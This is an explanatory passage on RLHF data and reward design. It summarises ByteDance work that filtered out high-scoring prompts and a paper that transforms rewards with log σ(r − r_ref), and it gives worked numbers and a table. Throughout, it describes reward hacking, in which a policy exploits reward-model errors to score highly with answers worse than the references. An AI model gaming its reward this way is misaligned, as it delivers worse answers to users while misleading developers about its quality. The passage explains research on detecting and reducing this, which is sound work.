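In RLHF, a high reward can mean that the policy has mastered a prompt or that it has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran into this problem at ByteDance when they added five million new prompts to an existing one million and saw no improvement.

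Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90 percent of the new prompts. But the researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. Reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10 percent of the new prompts in each subject area and added these to the original million. A model of about 150 billion parameters trained on the combined set scored 35.1 on their harder test set, compared with 34.0 when trained on the original prompts alone. In tests on a smaller model, keeping 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10 percent.

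On the smaller model, the selected prompts made little difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, performance levelled off with the original prompts but kept improving with the selected ones until step 4,000. This is consistent with high-scoring prompts doing harm mainly after the model has learned what it can from them. But the policy answered many of the discarded prompts badly, so they were not easy in any useful sense.

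Shen and colleagues also measured the entropy of responses, a rough guide to their variety, for a recipe that combined the prompt selection with more mathematics and coding early in training. Compared with ordinary training, entropy was higher on creative writing and role-play but lower on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The combined recipe therefore preserved variety where users are most likely to want it, though the measurement doesn't show how much the prompt selection contributed.

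Some of the discarded prompts were still useful. Performance improved slightly when the researchers put back the math and logic prompts, for which the reward model could check answers against known solutions. A high score on those prompts is more likely to reflect real competence. A model may still have something to learn from problems it can already solve, as with saturated problems in RLVR, which researchers have made useful again by adding a contrast. The selection also slightly lowered the larger model's scores on instruction following (by 0.4 points) and understanding context (by 0.7 points).

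### A reward with diminishing returns

Developers can also keep every prompt and reduce the incentive to improve answers that are already good. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer that counts as good enough. The new reward rises almost as fast as the old one when r is well below r_ref and is nearly flat when r is far above it.

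Suppose again that the bulleted answer to the rice question scores 0.1 higher than the prose one, with β at 0.05. The ordinary reward multiplies its odds by 7.4, however good both answers are. With the transformed reward, the multiplier depends on where the answers stand:

| Reward of the lower-scoring answer | Multiplier, ordinary reward | Multiplier, transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 below the reference | 7.4 | 7.1 |
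| Equal to the reference | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 above the reference | 7.4 | 1.26 |
| 4 above the reference | 7.4 | 1.03 |

This addresses the problem that RLHF rewards have no maximum. If both rice answers are far better than the reference, training does little to make the model adopt the bullets.

The choice of reference matters, though. To train for helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and set the reference near the 85th percentile of those answers' rewards. If the model has already mastered a prompt, that reference is an excellent answer, and many of the model's answers will score close to it. A trivial difference still has a substantial effect there. A fixed standard of "good enough" would protect mastered prompts better, but someone would have to set one for each prompt.

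The transformation also helps when developers add up several rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45 percent chance on helpfulness and a 99 percent chance on harmlessness. The sums of their ordinary rewards are about equal, because the second answer's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. With the transformed rewards and a KL penalty of strength 1, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. If accuracy had its own reward, the same approach might stop a very high score for pleasing the user from outweighing a factual mistake.

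Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The transformed reward produced higher win rates for a given distance from the starting model. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together with the ordinary rewards, performance declined once the model was far from its starting point, which they attribute to reward hacking. They compared whole runs, so the win rates don't show how much of the benefit came from prompts the model already handled well.

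The transformation would do much less in standard GRPO, which magnifies small reward differences when all the answers in a group have similar rewards. If half of a group's answers score 4.0 above the reference and the other half 4.1, the transformed rewards differ by only 0.0017, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. Dr. GRPO would preserve the benefit of the flatter reward.
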